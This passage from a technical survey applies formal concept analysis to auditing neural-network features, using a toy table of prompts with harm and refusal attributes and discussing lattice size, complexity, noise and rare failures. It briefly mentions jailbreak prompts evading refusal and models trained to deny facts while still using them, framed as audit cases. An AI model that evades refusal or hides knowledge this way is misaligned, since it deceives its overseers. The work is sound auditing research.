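where the 1 again stands for the full attribute set. The size of the dictionary does not appear in this bound. For k = 20, each input contributes at most 1,048,576 intents, and for k = 40 about 1.1 trillion. With 10,000 inputs, the bound is about 10 billion in one case and 11 quadrillion in the other. Real lattices should be well below it, since a subset of a row is an intent only if it is exactly what some group of rows has in common.

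### Measured sizes

Hirth and Hanika computed the lattices of their five larger fruit classifiers, with 16 and with 32 neurons in the last hidden layer. They don't state whether the rows were images or the 131 classes of fruit and vegetables. Their partial diagrams of these lattices have classes as objects, which suggests that the rows were classes and the crosses came from the network's output weights.

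Suppose we fill a table of 131 rows and n columns by flipping a fair coin for each cell. If s rows have all the attributes in a set of size j, the set is closed with probability (1 − 2⁻ˢ)ⁿ⁻ʲ, because each of the other n − j attributes must be missing from at least one of those rows. Summing these probabilities over all sets gives the expected number of concepts. A similar sum applies to paired columns.

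| Columns | Neurons | Measured concepts | Upper bound | Coin-flip table with 131 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 16 | 5,200 to 6,573 | 65,536 | about 6,400 |
| Positive only | 32 | 150,884 to 198,152 | 4.3 billion | about 180,000 |
| Paired | 16 | 126,487 to 134,100 | 43 million | about 140,000 |
| Paired | 32 | 3.5 to 3.8 million | 1.9 quadrillion | about 3.9 million |

The last measured range is the one in Hirth and Hanika's text. Their appendix also lists a network with 3.2 million concepts.

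The measured lattices are far smaller than the upper bounds allow, but they are about as large as lattices of random tables with the same shape, so their small size is not a sign of order in the networks. Hirth and Hanika suggest that the size of the lattice is an upper bound on the number of concepts a network has learned. That may be true, but random tables give nearly the same bound, so an auditor can learn almost nothing from the size about what the network knows.

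These figures also don't show how large a lattice of activations would be. A table of prompts could have thousands of rows, and adding a row never removes a concept. Doubling the number of neurons multiplied the number of concepts in the paired lattices by about 28. If every further doubling did the same, the lattice for a network with 1,024 neurons in its last hidden layer, the fewest of any of the ImageNet networks, would have about 65 trillion concepts. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that a complete lattice is realistic for dozens of neurons but not for thousands.

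### Large lattices with small bases, and the reverse

The stem base describes which sets of attributes are not closed. In the table where each object lacks one attribute, every set is closed, so the lattice has 2ⁿ concepts and the stem base is empty. A basis stays small when the attributes combine freely apart from a few simple constraints. If the only regularity in a table of a hundred features were that refusal never occurs without harm, the stem base would be the single rule r → h, however many concepts the lattice had.

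Mutually exclusive attributes have the opposite effect, giving a small lattice and a large stem base. The local code that Endres and Földiák simulated, with one neuron for each of ten images, has a lattice of only twelve concepts. But every pair of neurons is a pseudo-intent, because each neuron alone is closed and no image activates both. The stem base therefore has 45 rules, all with support zero. With 10,000 features, no two of which ever fire together, it would have about 50 million. Sparse features are likely to produce many rules of this kind.

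Rules with high support can be just as numerous. Kuznetsov's *On the Intractability of Computing the Duquenne-Guigues Base* (2004) constructs a table with 3n objects, 2n + 1 attributes and 2ⁿ pseudo-intents. The attributes are m₀ and n pairs. Each of the first n objects has every attribute except m₀ and both members of one pair. Each of the other 2n objects has m₀ and all but one of the paired attributes.

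If we choose one attribute from every pair, none of the first n objects has all of the chosen attributes, so every object that does also has m₀. There are 2ⁿ ways to choose, and each gives a separate rule in the stem base with m₀ as its conclusion. For n = 20, the table has only 60 rows and 41 columns, but its stem base has more than a million of these rules, each supported by a third of the rows. Together, these rules mean that m₀ is present whenever at least one member of every pair is. An implication can't contain "or", so the basis has to list every case. Something similar could happen in a language model if several features represented nearly the same concept and any of them could contribute to a refusal.

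### NextClosure on the six prompts

The classic algorithm for computing a stem base is Bernhard Ganter's NextClosure, which Kuznetsov's 2019 textbook gives in pseudocode. It goes through sets of attributes in lectic order. To get this order for the six prompts, we fix the sequence c, f, h, r and read each set as a binary number in which c counts as 8, f as 4, h as 2 and r as 1. The set fh, for example, is number 6.

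The algorithm starts with the empty set and an empty list of rules. At each set, it computes the closure in the table. If the set is not closed, it is a pseudo-intent, and the algorithm adds a rule. It then finds the next set as follows:

1. Go through the attributes backwards, from r to c.
2. If the current set contains the attribute, delete it and move on.
3. Otherwise, add the attribute and apply the rules found so far. If this brings in no new attribute that comes earlier in the sequence than the one just added, the result is the next set. If it does, undo the addition and move on.

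| Step | Set | Closure in the table | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅ | ∅ | concept |
| 2 | r | hr | rule r → h |
| 3 | h | h | concept |
| 4 | hr | hr | concept |
| 5 | f | f | concept |
| 6 | fh | fh | concept |
| 7 | fhr | cfhr | rule fhr → c |
| 8 | c | c | concept |
| 9 | ch | chr | rule ch → r |
| 10 | chr | chr | concept |
| 11 | cf | cf | concept |
| 12 | cfhr | cfhr | concept, end |

To get from step 5 to step 6, the algorithm starts with f and first tries to add r. The rule r → h then brings in h, which comes before r, so the algorithm rejects r and adds h instead, which gives fh. It skips cr at step 8 for the same reason. At step 11, adding r to cf also fails for this reason, but adding h brings in r through ch → r. Since r comes after h, the algorithm accepts cfhr and stops. Of the sixteen possible sets, it has skipped fr, cr, cfr and cfh.

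Finding three rules took twelve steps because NextClosure visits every intent as well as every pseudo-intent. For the fruit classifiers with 32 neurons and paired columns, it would have to go through more than three million concepts, even if the basis had only a handful of rules. On the table with 40 rows and 1.1 trillion concepts, it would visit all of them and find no rule. (Kuznetsov's 2004 paper shows that a single scan of the table can detect that special case.)

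### What makes the problem hard

Listing concepts takes a long time only because there are so many. The textbook also describes Close-by-One, an algorithm that takes at most on the order of |M|² × |G| steps between one concept and the next, a property called polynomial delay. An auditor could at least stop such a program early and keep the concepts found so far. It is harder to predict how long the full list will be, because counting the concepts exactly is #P-complete, a result that Kuznetsov cites from a 2001 paper. This makes it as hard as counting the ways to satisfy a logical formula, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

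Listing pseudo-intents with even polynomial delay may not be possible. Kuznetsov proved in 2004 that counting them is #P-hard, by constructing for any graph a table whose pseudo-intents are the graph's minimal vertex covers (sets of vertices that touch every edge, but would not if any vertex were removed). Babin and Kuznetsov proved in 2010, as Babin recounts, that deciding whether a given set is a pseudo-intent is coNP-complete. A "no" answer to such a problem always has a short proof, but no fast general method for finding the answer is known.

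The order in which an algorithm lists the pseudo-intents also matters. *Hardness of Enumerating Pseudo-Intents in the Lectic Order* (Distel) showed that, given a table and n of its pseudo-intents, it is coNP-hard to decide whether they are the first n in lectic order. *On the complexity of enumerating pseudo-intents* (Distel and Sertkaya, 2011) proved that no algorithm can list pseudo-intents in a specified lexicographic order with polynomial delay unless P = NP. It also showed that listing them without a required order is at least as hard as listing the minimal transversals of a hypergraph, which are the minimal sets that share an element with every set in a given collection.

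These papers left open whether the whole stem base can be computed efficiently in general. Babin's 2026 result showed that it cannot, unless P = NP. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro produced the main proof. The theorem behind that result matters even more for an audit. Given a table and a list of rules that all hold in it, deciding whether every other valid rule follows from the list is coNP-complete, even if no rule on the list has more than three attributes in its premise. An auditor can quickly check each rule in a report, and any missing rule that somebody points out, but there is no known fast way to confirm that nothing is missing.

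These results concern the worst case. A table of activations may be much easier, and the only way to find out is to run a program on it.

### What current programs can handle

The lattice for the fruit classifiers is easy to compute. For 131 rows, 64 paired columns and 3.8 million concepts, the textbook's bound for Close-by-One is about 2 × 10¹² single-bit operations, ignoring constant factors. A laptop that processes 64 bits at once, a billion times a second, would need about half a minute.

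*Formal Concept Analysis and Homotopical Combinatorics* (2025) reports that many enumerations that once required computing clusters now run on typical laptops. It used PCbO, a parallel program for listing concepts. In the published version of PCbO, each thread's counter can overflow above 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.1 billion concepts, so totals at this scale are worth checking. The order of rows and columns doesn't affect the lattice but can affect the running time. Kuznetsov's textbook recommends sorting the objects by how many attributes they have, which often helps in practice but doesn't improve the worst case.

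Programs for the stem base have gained less from this progress. Close-by-One lists concepts quickly because it builds each extent by intersecting sets it already has, but *LinCbO* found that this shortcut does not work for the stem base. To apply rules quickly, a program can give each rule a counter of the premise attributes still missing and add the conclusion when the counter reaches zero. LinCbO gets most of its speed from reusing these counters from one set to the next instead of starting again. It was the fastest method overall in the paper's tests. Another method, which adds the attributes one at a time, was sometimes faster but ran out of memory on several datasets.

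Reading the rules may limit an audit more than computing them does. *Space efficient implementation of hypergraph dualization in the D-basis algorithm* (2025) describes a standard test table with 10 rows and 22 attributes. The table's canonical direct unit basis, in which every rule has a single attribute as its conclusion, has about 1,500 rules. The D-basis, a subset of these rules, has about 800, which is still more than most auditors would read. An algorithm can compute the D-basis without building the lattice, but the D-basis contains considerably more rules than the stem base.

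### Ways to compute less

An auditor can limit the size of the lattice by using fewer columns, since twenty attributes allow at most about a million concepts. Deleting columns doesn't change the rules among the remaining attributes, because whether A → B holds depends only on the columns in A and B, but it removes every rule that involves a deleted column. If we remove harm from the six prompts, the only rule left is fr → c, which has no support, and the output would contain no sign that refusal depends on anything. Choosing the columns in advance also limits the audit to ties between attributes that somebody thought to include.

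Another option is to keep all columns but compute rules for a single conclusion, such as refusal. Kuznetsov's textbook shows how to do this with minimal transversals. Of the prompts without refusal, only those with the largest rows need to be considered, which are prompt 5 (cf) and prompt 6 (fh). A premise for refusal must contain an attribute that prompt 5 lacks and an attribute that prompt 6 lacks. Apart from refusal itself, prompt 5 lacks only h and prompt 6 lacks only c, so the only minimal premise is ch. This finds ch → r without visiting the rest of the lattice. It does not avoid the worst case, because the million rules in the table with 60 rows all have the same conclusion.

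Computing single closures on demand takes the least computation. Hirth and Hanika point out that implications don't require the full lattice. Even for 10,000 prompts and 16,000 features, one closure involves at most 160 million cells, which the laptop above could process in a few milliseconds. But it is hard to know which combinations of features to test. In the six prompts, chemistry and harm together entail refusal, though neither does alone, so an auditor who tested only single features would miss the implication. With 16,000 features, there are about 128 million pairs to try and about 680 billion triples.

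An auditor worried about one input can restrict the lattice to the concepts that contain it, as Hirth and Hanika did for plum. If k features are active on the input, at most 2ᵏ concepts contain it. The restricted lattice can show what the input has in common with others, but a rule that holds among these concepts may fail on inputs outside them.

Another option is to keep only the concepts that a single object or attribute generates. Dolques, Braud and colleagues (2026) study this reduced structure, which they call an AOC-poset, in *Convergence issues in Relational Concept Analysis based on AOC-posets*. It has at most |G| + |M| concepts. For the six prompts, it keeps seven of the nine concepts, all but the top and bottom. For a fruit classifier with 32 neurons and paired columns, it would keep at most 195 out of several million.

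The AOC-poset preserves the information in the table, and entailments between single attributes remain visible, since the concept for refusal is still below the one for harm. But it omits most of the overlaps between rows. Two concepts may no longer have a most general concept below both of them, so for a rule like ch → r the auditor has to find all the remaining concepts below both chemistry and harm and check that each is also below refusal. When the analysis covers several linked tables, such as one describing prompts and another describing the tokens in them, the usual procedure repeats until nothing changes. Dolques and colleagues found that with AOC-posets this procedure may never stop.

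Auditors can also drop rare combinations, which leads to iceberg lattices, or learn an approximate basis from a sample. All of these methods except the AOC-poset give up completeness in some way. If h → r doesn't follow from a complete stem base, some prompt in the table has harm without refusal. Auditors can't conclude this from a partial list, which may omit h → r only because nobody looked for it. They can still test any rule they can name by computing one closure, but they may miss the rules that nobody expected, which are the main reason to compute a basis.

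## Noise, exceptions and rare patterns

A single exception refutes an implication. This is reasonable if every cell is correct, but a table of activations will contain errors. Besson, Robardet and Boulicaut (2006), in *Mining a new fault-tolerant pattern type*, point out that yes-or-no tables computed from experimental data commonly miss some crosses. Exact implications therefore don't satisfy the third premise of the audit argument, robustness to noise. Several methods tolerate errors, but each gives up some inference, and some also hide the failures an auditor is looking for.

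### The effect of one wrong cell

Suppose that r → h is true of a model and that 100 prompts support it. If each prompt independently has a 1% chance of losing its harm cross, the rule still holds in the data only if all 100 prompts keep their crosses, which has probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

| Supporting prompts | 0.1% of crosses lost | 1% lost | 5% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
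| 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | practically 0 |

The rules with the most evidence are therefore the most likely to disappear. At an error rate of only about 0.07%, a rule with 1,000 supporting prompts has an even chance of disappearing. Real error rates can be much higher. The "crosswalk" neuron that Dalal and colleagues accepted was inactive on 11% of the new crosswalk images. At that rate, a rule that concludes "crosswalk" and has 100 supporting inputs would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of surviving.

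False crosses can also refute a rule. If the other 900 prompts in a table of 1,000 all lack harm, and each has a 0.1% chance of gaining a false refusal cross, there is about a 41% chance that none of them refutes r → h. With the 1% loss of harm crosses as well, the rule has a 15% chance of still holding in the table.

Noise can also create a rule by removing its exceptions. If the harm feature had missed the burglary story, h → r would hold in the six prompts, and the auditor would see no failure to refuse. A false rule with three exceptions is much less likely to appear, because all three would have to be missed. If each has an independent 1% chance of being missed, that happens once in a million tables. Noise most easily creates rules that have a single exception, and a rare but dangerous failure may well be that exception.

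A false refusal cross for the bedtime story also changes the lattice. It adds two concepts, with the intents r and fr, which raises the total from nine to eleven. In general, one wrong cell can at most double the number of concepts, because the error is equivalent to deleting the affected row and adding it back with the wrong cell. Deleting a row never adds an intent, and adding one creates at most one new intent for each old one, consisting of the attributes that the old intent shares with the row.

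The number of concepts can double repeatedly as errors accumulate. A table of 20 prompts and 20 features with a cross in every cell has one concept. If each prompt loses one cross, in a different column each time, the table becomes the worst case described earlier, with just over a million concepts, although only 5% of its cells are wrong. This is an extreme case, but *Approaches to the selection of relevant concepts* (Klimushkin and Obiedkov, 2010) also describes lattices built on noisy data as typically large and hard to interpret.

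These calculations assume that errors are independent. A harm feature that never fires on prompts in one language would produce many exceptions at once, and they would look like a real pattern. None of the methods below can detect this kind of error from the table alone.

### Iceberg lattices

When a concept lattice grows too large, one option is to keep only its top. *Computing Iceberg Concept Lattices with TITANIC* (Stumme, Taouil and colleagues, 2002) defines the iceberg lattice as the set of all concepts whose support reaches a chosen minimum. This set may lack a lowest element, so the paper adds one to make it a lattice.

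At a minimum support of two prompts, the six-prompt example keeps five of its nine concepts:

| Intent | Support | In the iceberg? |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 6 | yes |
| c | 3 | yes |
| f | 3 | yes |
| h | 3 | yes |
| hr | 2 | yes |
| cf | 1 | no |
| fh | 1 | no |
| chr | 1 | no |
| cfhr | 0 | no |

The iceberg no longer contains the concept fh (fiction with harm), which describes the one harmful prompt on which refusal was inactive. An auditor can still tell that one harmful prompt went without refusal, because harm has support 3 and harm with refusal has support 2, but the iceberg doesn't connect that prompt to fiction. Only r → h remains visible of the three rules in the stem base.

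The TITANIC algorithm counts the objects that have each single attribute, then each pair, then each triple, and so on. It never extends a set whose count, or support, falls below the minimum, because adding attributes can't increase the support. It also finds closures from the counts alone, since an attribute belongs to the closure of a set exactly when adding it leaves the support unchanged. In the example, r and hr both have support 2, so h belongs to the closure of r. The other five pairs have support 0 or 1, so the algorithm stops without counting any triples.

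In a database of 8,416 mushrooms with 80 attributes, Stumme and colleagues found that the full lattice has 32,086 concepts. A minimum support of 55% leaves 32 of them, 70% leaves 12, and 85% leaves 7. They also timed two algorithms on full lattices. On the mushroom data, TITANIC took 98 seconds and NextClosure took 528. On a second database with 141 attributes, NextClosure was faster for 1,000 rows (16 seconds against 31) but slower for 10,000 (1,432 against 480). TITANIC was faster there because it reads the table once for each size of set, whereas NextClosure rereads it for every concept.

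The smaller diagrams are easy to read, and every implication in them holds for the whole database. One, with 78.5% support, is that mushrooms with free, closely spaced gills have a white veil. But "poisonous" does not appear in any of the three icebergs. Stumme and colleagues were not trying to separate poisonous mushrooms from edible ones. An auditor who raises the minimum support to make a diagram readable could unintentionally leave out the most important attribute in the same way.

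An iceberg removes rare concepts but does not correct wrong cells in common ones. With the false refusal cross for the bedtime story, refusal has support 3, so the iceberg keeps the concept r, which exists only because of this error, and r → h still fails. The real concept fh is missing from the iceberg.

### Partial implications and the Luxenburger basis

An analyst can tolerate errors in common concepts by accepting rules with exceptions. Such a rule, together with its confidence, is called a partial implication. Kwuida and Ignatov (2021), in *On Interpretability and Similarity in Concept-Based Machine Learning*, note that these rules later appeared in data mining as association rules.

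The Luxenburger basis, named after Michael Luxenburger, is a compact list of partial implications. It has one rule for each pair of neighbouring concepts, meaning a concept and a subconcept with nothing between them. If their intents are B₁ and B₂, the rule is B₁ → B₂, and its confidence is the support of B₂ divided by the support of B₁. Leaving out rules with a confidence of zero, the example has ten:

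- h → r with 2/3
- ∅ → c, ∅ → f, ∅ → h and hr → c with 1/2
- c → f, c → hr, f → c, f → h and h → f with 1/3

The confidence of a rule with an empty premise is the share of all prompts that have its conclusion. Other confidences come from multiplying the confidences along a path in the lattice. For h → c, the path goes from h to hr to chr, so the confidence is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. If a premise or a combination of attributes isn't closed, the stem base supplies its closure first.

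Partial implications are robust to scattered errors. If 100 prompts support r → h and each loses its harm cross with probability 1%, the confidence stays at 0.95 or above more than 99.9% of the time, whereas the exact rule holds 37% of the time. But a minimum confidence of 0.95 allows real exceptions as well as errors. With 10,000 harmful prompts, an auditor could accept h → r even though refusal was really inactive on 500 of them.

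Partial implications also don't obey the Armstrong rules. An exact rule stays valid when an attribute is added to its premise, but h → r has confidence 2/3 while fh → r has confidence 0, because the only harmful story has no refusal.

Chaining also fails when rules have exceptions. Suppose harm is active on 900 prompts in a test set, and refusal is active on 810 of them. Suppose also that 100 prompts in the set use the same jailbreak, a wording meant to get around a model's safeguards, and that harm is active on 90 of those. The rules "jailbreak → harm" and "harm → refusal" then both have a confidence of 0.9. But the 90 prompts with harm active and refusal inactive may be exactly the 90 jailbreak prompts with harm active. If refusal is also inactive on the other ten jailbreak prompts, "jailbreak → refusal" has a confidence of 0.

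There is a guarantee, but it depends on how common the attributes are. If A → B and B → C both have a confidence of 0.9, the confidence of A → C is at least

0.9 − 0.1 × (support of B ÷ support of A).

When A and B are equally common, this is 0.8. When B is nine times as common as A, as in the test set, it is zero. Chaining is therefore least reliable when it goes from a rare premise to a common one, so an auditor interested in an unusual attack has to measure the combined rule directly.

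### Concept stability

Another approach keeps the exact definition of a concept and asks how much each concept depends on particular objects. The stability of a concept with extent A and intent B is the share of subsets of A that still have exactly B in common:

|{C ⊆ A : C′ = B}| ÷ 2^|A|.

*Scalable Estimates of Concept Stability* (Buzmakov, Kuznetsov and Napoli, 2014) gives the example of a concept with four objects. Eleven of the sixteen subsets of its extent have the same intent as the whole extent, so its stability is 0.69. Kwuida and Ignatov note that data miners rediscovered the measure as robustness, the probability that an intent survives when each object stays in the table with probability α. Stability is robustness at α = 0.5.

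The measure can reveal a concept that depends on one wrong cell. Suppose 100 prompts have harm and should all have refusal too, but one is missing its refusal cross. The concept with intent h exists only because of that prompt. Any subset without it also has refusal in common, so the stability of h can't exceed one half, while the stability of hr can be close to 1. The same is true if the cross is missing because the model really failed to refuse. An auditor can therefore use low stability to find concepts that depend on few prompts, but has to inspect the prompt to determine whether the cell is wrong.

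In the six-prompt example, the concepts c and f have a stability of 0.625, hr and fh have 0.5, and h has 0.375. An analyst who dropped concepts with a stability below 0.5 would therefore lose h, the concept of harm. The most specific concept above both hr and fh would then be the top of the lattice, so the diagram would no longer show that they have harm in common. After filtering by stability, an analyst can no longer rely on the diagram to show what concepts share, because the stable concepts may not form a lattice with the original meets and joins.

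Stability also penalizes rare concepts. A concept with a single object scores at most 0.5, unless its intent is the full attribute set, whereas one with ten objects can reach 0.999. An α nearer to 1 reduces the penalty. At α = 0.9, the robustness of fh is 0.9.

Computing stability exactly is #P-complete, but there is a quick estimate. Kuznetsov and Makhalova (2018), in *On interestingness measures of formal concepts*, give the bounds

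Δ − log₂|M| ≤ −log₂(1 − stability) ≤ Δ,

where Δ is the smallest number of objects that a concept loses on the way to any of its direct subconcepts. In a table with 1,000 attributes, a concept with Δ = 20 has a stability above 0.999.

Kuznetsov and Makhalova also tested how well such measures pick out real concepts in noisy data. Four of their five tables had 300 or 400 objects, 4 or 6 attributes and simple lattices, and the fifth was a part of the mushroom database with 500 objects and 14 attributes. They flipped each cell with a fixed probability, recomputed the lattice and scored every concept. They judged each measure by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen original concept scores higher than a randomly chosen spurious one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

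Robustness with α at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 gave the most consistent results. The quick estimates of stability had an AUC above 0.7, but they got worse as noise increased, because they depend on neighbouring concepts and noise adds neighbours. A measure of how specific the attributes are to a concept's objects ranged from 0.67 to 0.95 depending on the table, and measures based on the similarity of objects were close to chance. For most measures, the structure of the lattice mattered more than the amount of noise, so an auditor can't assume that a measure that works on one set of prompts will work on another. The tables also had at most 14 attributes, far fewer than the number of features in an SAE dictionary.

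Another drawback of scoring is that the analyst usually has to build the noisy lattice first. *Recovering noisy contexts with probabilistic formal concepts* (2016) argues that this can take exponential effort and leave many ambiguous concepts, so it uses a probabilistic definition of a concept instead. Kuznetsov and Makhalova point to a less radical remedy, an algorithm called Sofia that computes only the most stable concepts.

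### Fault-tolerant concepts

A fault-tolerant concept is a block of crosses that may have a few gaps. Besson, Pensa and colleagues, in *Constraint-based mining of fault-tolerant patterns from Boolean data*, compare three definitions from 2004 and 2005. The strictest has two parameters, δ and ε, and three conditions:

1. Each row and each column of the block has at most δ gaps.
2. Each row outside the block has at least ε more gaps in the block's columns than any row inside, and likewise for columns.
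3. No larger block satisfies both of these conditions.

With δ = 0 and ε = 1, these are ordinary formal concepts.

In the six-prompt example, setting both parameters to 1 makes prompts 2, 3 and 6 a valid block with harm and refusal. Its only gap is the missing refusal cross for the burglary story. No other prompt or attribute can be added, because the other three prompts lack both harm and refusal, and chemistry and fiction each have two gaps in rows 2, 3 and 6. The method treats the one failure to refuse as if it were a measurement error, so an auditor would read the block as "harmful prompts, refused".

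Besson and colleagues tested the definitions on a table of 30 objects and 15 properties with three planted blocks of ten objects and five properties each. They made 40 noisy versions by changing between 1% and 40% of the values at random. They scored each collection of patterns by its overlap with the planted blocks, with penalties for missing and extra patterns. Below 5% noise, the strict definition with δ = 3 and ε at 2 or 3 recovered exactly the three planted blocks. It scored best of the three definitions up to about 15% noise, and the two looser ones scored slightly better above that. All three generally scored better than formal concepts. However, the comparison uses the best parameters for each definition, which Besson and colleagues could identify only because they knew the planted blocks, and an auditor wouldn't know the true patterns.

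Their second test used records of 329 children with meningitis and 60 clinical properties. Requiring at least ten patients and five properties still left 354,366 formal concepts, which took five seconds to compute. The strict definition with δ = 1 and ε = 2 reduced this to 75,378 patterns but took 25 minutes, and with ε = 1 the computation was infeasible. They then looked for patterns in which "bacteria detected" had at least one gap. With ε = 3 they found only one, which covered 14 patients and 11 properties. All 14 had the bacterial form of the disease, and all the properties were compatible with it. Tolerance can therefore recover a real group that exact concepts split up. But a looser definition that allowed five gaps per column produced patterns that included both the presence and the absence of bacteria.

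Blocks with gaps lack the connection between extents and intents that closures and implication bases depend on. Under one of the looser definitions, the same set of objects can belong to two blocks with different attributes. Under the strict definition, each set of objects has at most one set of attributes, but a larger set of objects no longer has to have fewer attributes. An auditor can report such a block as a group of prompts that mostly share some features, but can't derive implications from it.

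### Graded attributes

Some errors come from the threshold that turns a number into a cross. Fuzzy formal concept analysis avoids the threshold by letting each cell hold a degree between 0 and 1. Rules then also hold to a degree. If an object has attribute a to degree x and attribute b to degree y, the Łukasiewicz implication, a common choice, gives the rule a → b the degree min(1, 1 − x + y) for that object. This degree is 1 if y is at least x, and 1 − (x − y) otherwise. The rule's degree in the whole table is its lowest degree for any object.

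In the earlier threshold example, the three prompts had harm activations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. If their refusal degrees are 1, 1 and 0, r → h holds to degree 0.6, because prompt 2 has full refusal but only 0.6 harm. The converse h → r holds to degree 0.8, because prompt 3 has 0.2 harm and no refusal. With these degrees, the auditor does not have to choose between a threshold at which a rule holds and one at which it fails.

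Graded rules can also be chained with a known limit on the loss. If a → b and b → c both hold to degree 0.9, then a → c holds to at least degree 0.8, regardless of how common the attributes are. Each further rule of degree 0.9 lowers this minimum by 0.1, so it reaches zero for a chain of ten rules.

But the worst object determines the degree to which a graded rule holds. In the six-prompt table, where all degrees are 0 or 1, h → r holds to degree 0 because of the burglary story, just as the exact rule fails. Grading therefore reduces the effect of small errors in many cells but doesn't protect against one badly wrong cell. It also leaves "holds" without a single, definite meaning. Another standard definition, due to Gödel, gives a → b the degree 1 if y is at least x and the degree y otherwise, which lowers h → r in the three-prompt example from 0.8 to 0. The analyst also has to decide how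 to rescale activations to the range from 0 to 1, which can matter as much as the choice of a threshold.

### Keeping rare but dangerous patterns

Methods that filter by frequency treat rare patterns as unimportant. Huang (2025), in *Probabilistic and reinforced mining of association rules*, argues that the usual frequency measures handle rarity and uncertainty poorly, and proposes Bayesian alternatives that start from prior knowledge. An auditor can also adjust the frequencies themselves.

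The simplest adjustment is to measure support within a risk category. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts ask about poisons, and refusal is inactive on 20 of these. The failures make up only 0.2% of all prompts, so an iceberg with a minimum support of 1% would omit them, but they make up 20% of the category. In the six-prompt example, the concept fh has a support of one third among the three harmful prompts. However, a rule that holds within a category may not hold in the full table. Among the harmful prompts, c → r holds, but in the full table refusal is active on only one of the three chemistry prompts. The auditor can therefore report ch → r, which includes the category in the premise, but not c → r.

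Oversampling means writing more prompts of the dangerous kind. If an auditor adds nine stories like the one about the burglary, with the same two features active, fh rises from one prompt in six to ten in fifteen, and its stability rises from 0.5 to above 0.999. But the confidence of h → r falls from 2/3 to 1/6 because of the auditor's choice of prompts, even though the model hasn't changed. Counting each of the ten stories as a tenth of a prompt restores the confidence to 2/3. Ten rewordings of one story are also much weaker evidence than ten different stories, although both give the same stability.

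Weighting the existing prompts can have a similar effect without adding any. If each harmful prompt in the example counts as two, an iceberg with a minimum total of two keeps seven of the nine concepts, including fh. TITANIC can compute it without modification, since adding an attribute still can't increase the total. Kuznetsov and Makhalova describe another scheme, which weights attributes and scores a concept by the average, maximum or minimum weight in its intent. With a weight of 1 for harm, 0 for everything else and the maximum as the score, this scheme keeps every concept whose intent includes harm, however rare.

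All three adjustments require the auditor to know which prompts or attributes are dangerous. If the auditor uses the harm feature to assign prompts to the risk category, a harmful prompt that the feature misses gets no extra weight and may drop out of the analysis. It is safer to assign categories based on the request in each prompt.

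## Implications between named concepts in language models

An auditor can start from a named concept instead of a neuron that still needs a name. The auditor takes examples that have a property and examples that lack it, finds what separates them in the model's representations, and uses that as the column. Rules between such columns are readable immediately. But somebody has to supply the concepts and usually the labels, so a rule may come from the labels rather than the model.

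### Tables from fill-in probabilities

A masked language model, such as BERT, learns to predict hidden words from the text on both sides of them. Xiong and Staab (2025), in *From Tokens to Lattices*, used this ability to build formal contexts without examining the model's activations. They wrote sentence patterns with two blanks, such as "The ___ is an animal that can ___", filled one blank and recorded the model's probability for each candidate in the other. For each topic they used three patterns and took the average or maximum of the three probabilities. They rescaled the logarithms of the results to run from 0 to 1 across the table and put a cross wherever the value exceeded a threshold. One prompt gives a whole row or column, so each table took at most a minute to build.

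They compared the results with three reference tables. One test was to decide whether an object belongs to a concept, meaning that it has all of the concept's attributes. The scores below are F1, which combines precision (the share of positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives found). The baseline uses the distance between the model's vectors for the object and the attribute. Each row shows the model with the best fill-in score.

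| Topic | Objects × attributes | Cells with a cross | F1 from fill-ins | F1 from distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions and official languages | 165 × 45 | 2.6% | 0.709 | 0.231 |
| Animals and behaviours | 354 × 25 | 40.3% | 0.651 | 0.292 |
| Diseases and symptoms | 122 × 33 | 6.8% | 0.611 | 0.345 |

The disease scores come from BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical text. The ordinary BERT models scored 0.1 or less on diseases. For animals, BioBERT did no better with fill-ins (0.631) than with distances (0.632), so fill-ins do not always improve the results.

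Xiong and Staab also ranked the candidates for each blank. The best model put a correct language first 75% of the time, whereas a random choice among 45 languages would succeed about 2% of the time. For animals, a correct answer came first only 7% to 8% of the time. Xiong and Staab suggest that BERT saw more about regions and languages in its Wikipedia training data. The measure may also understate performance on animals, because an animal has about ten of the 25 behaviours on average and only one of them can be first.

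The lattice for regions contained a concept without a common name, the regions where people speak both German and French, such as Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium. Xiong and Staab present this as a concept that the model discovered, but a lattice contains such a concept whenever at least one row of the table has crosses for both languages. The discovery is therefore no more reliable than the individual cells for those countries.

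The main limitation for an audit is that these tables describe what a model would write. A model trained to deny a fact, like those of Cywiński and colleagues, could give the right answer a low probability and still use the fact elsewhere. Also, most current language models predict only the next token, so the open blank has to come at the end of the sentence.

### Attributes as directions with thresholds

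In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong moved from a model's outputs to its internal vectors. Each object is a word or phrase, and its vector v is the model's last hidden state, averaged over the tokens and then over synonyms such as "German shepherd" and "alsatian". Each attribute m has a direction d and a threshold τ, and an object gets a cross for m when

v · d ≥ τ.

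This is the same kind of cut-off as for a single neuron, except that the direction can combine all the coordinates. The points that satisfy the inequality form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept with several attributes is the intersection of their half-spaces. For example, "bird of prey" is the region where both "flies" and "hunts" hold.

To find a direction, Xiong takes the objects labelled as having the attribute and those labelled as lacking it, and computes

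d = (Σ₊ + Σ₋ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋).

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average vectors of the two groups, Σ₊ and Σ₋ describe how each group spreads around its average, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The threshold lies halfway between the groups' average positions along the direction.

Implications mostly aren't part of this geometry. If the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, then every pattern of yes and no occurs at some point in the space. Some point has refusal without harm, for instance, so r → h can't hold throughout the space. It holds for the tested objects only if none of them is at such a point. Xiong's experiments fit at most 184 directions in spaces with thousands of dimensions, so the directions are almost certainly independent. An auditor therefore has to check where the inputs fall, because the angle between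 two directions isn't enough to infer a rule.

### The soft inclusion score

Few real attributes separate perfectly, so Xiong replaces exact inclusion with a score. A concept's profile π lists its average projection onto each attribute direction, scaled so that the whole profile has length 1. The degree to which A falls under B is

Inclusion(A ⊑ B) = Σ φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) ÷ Σ φ(π_B(m)),

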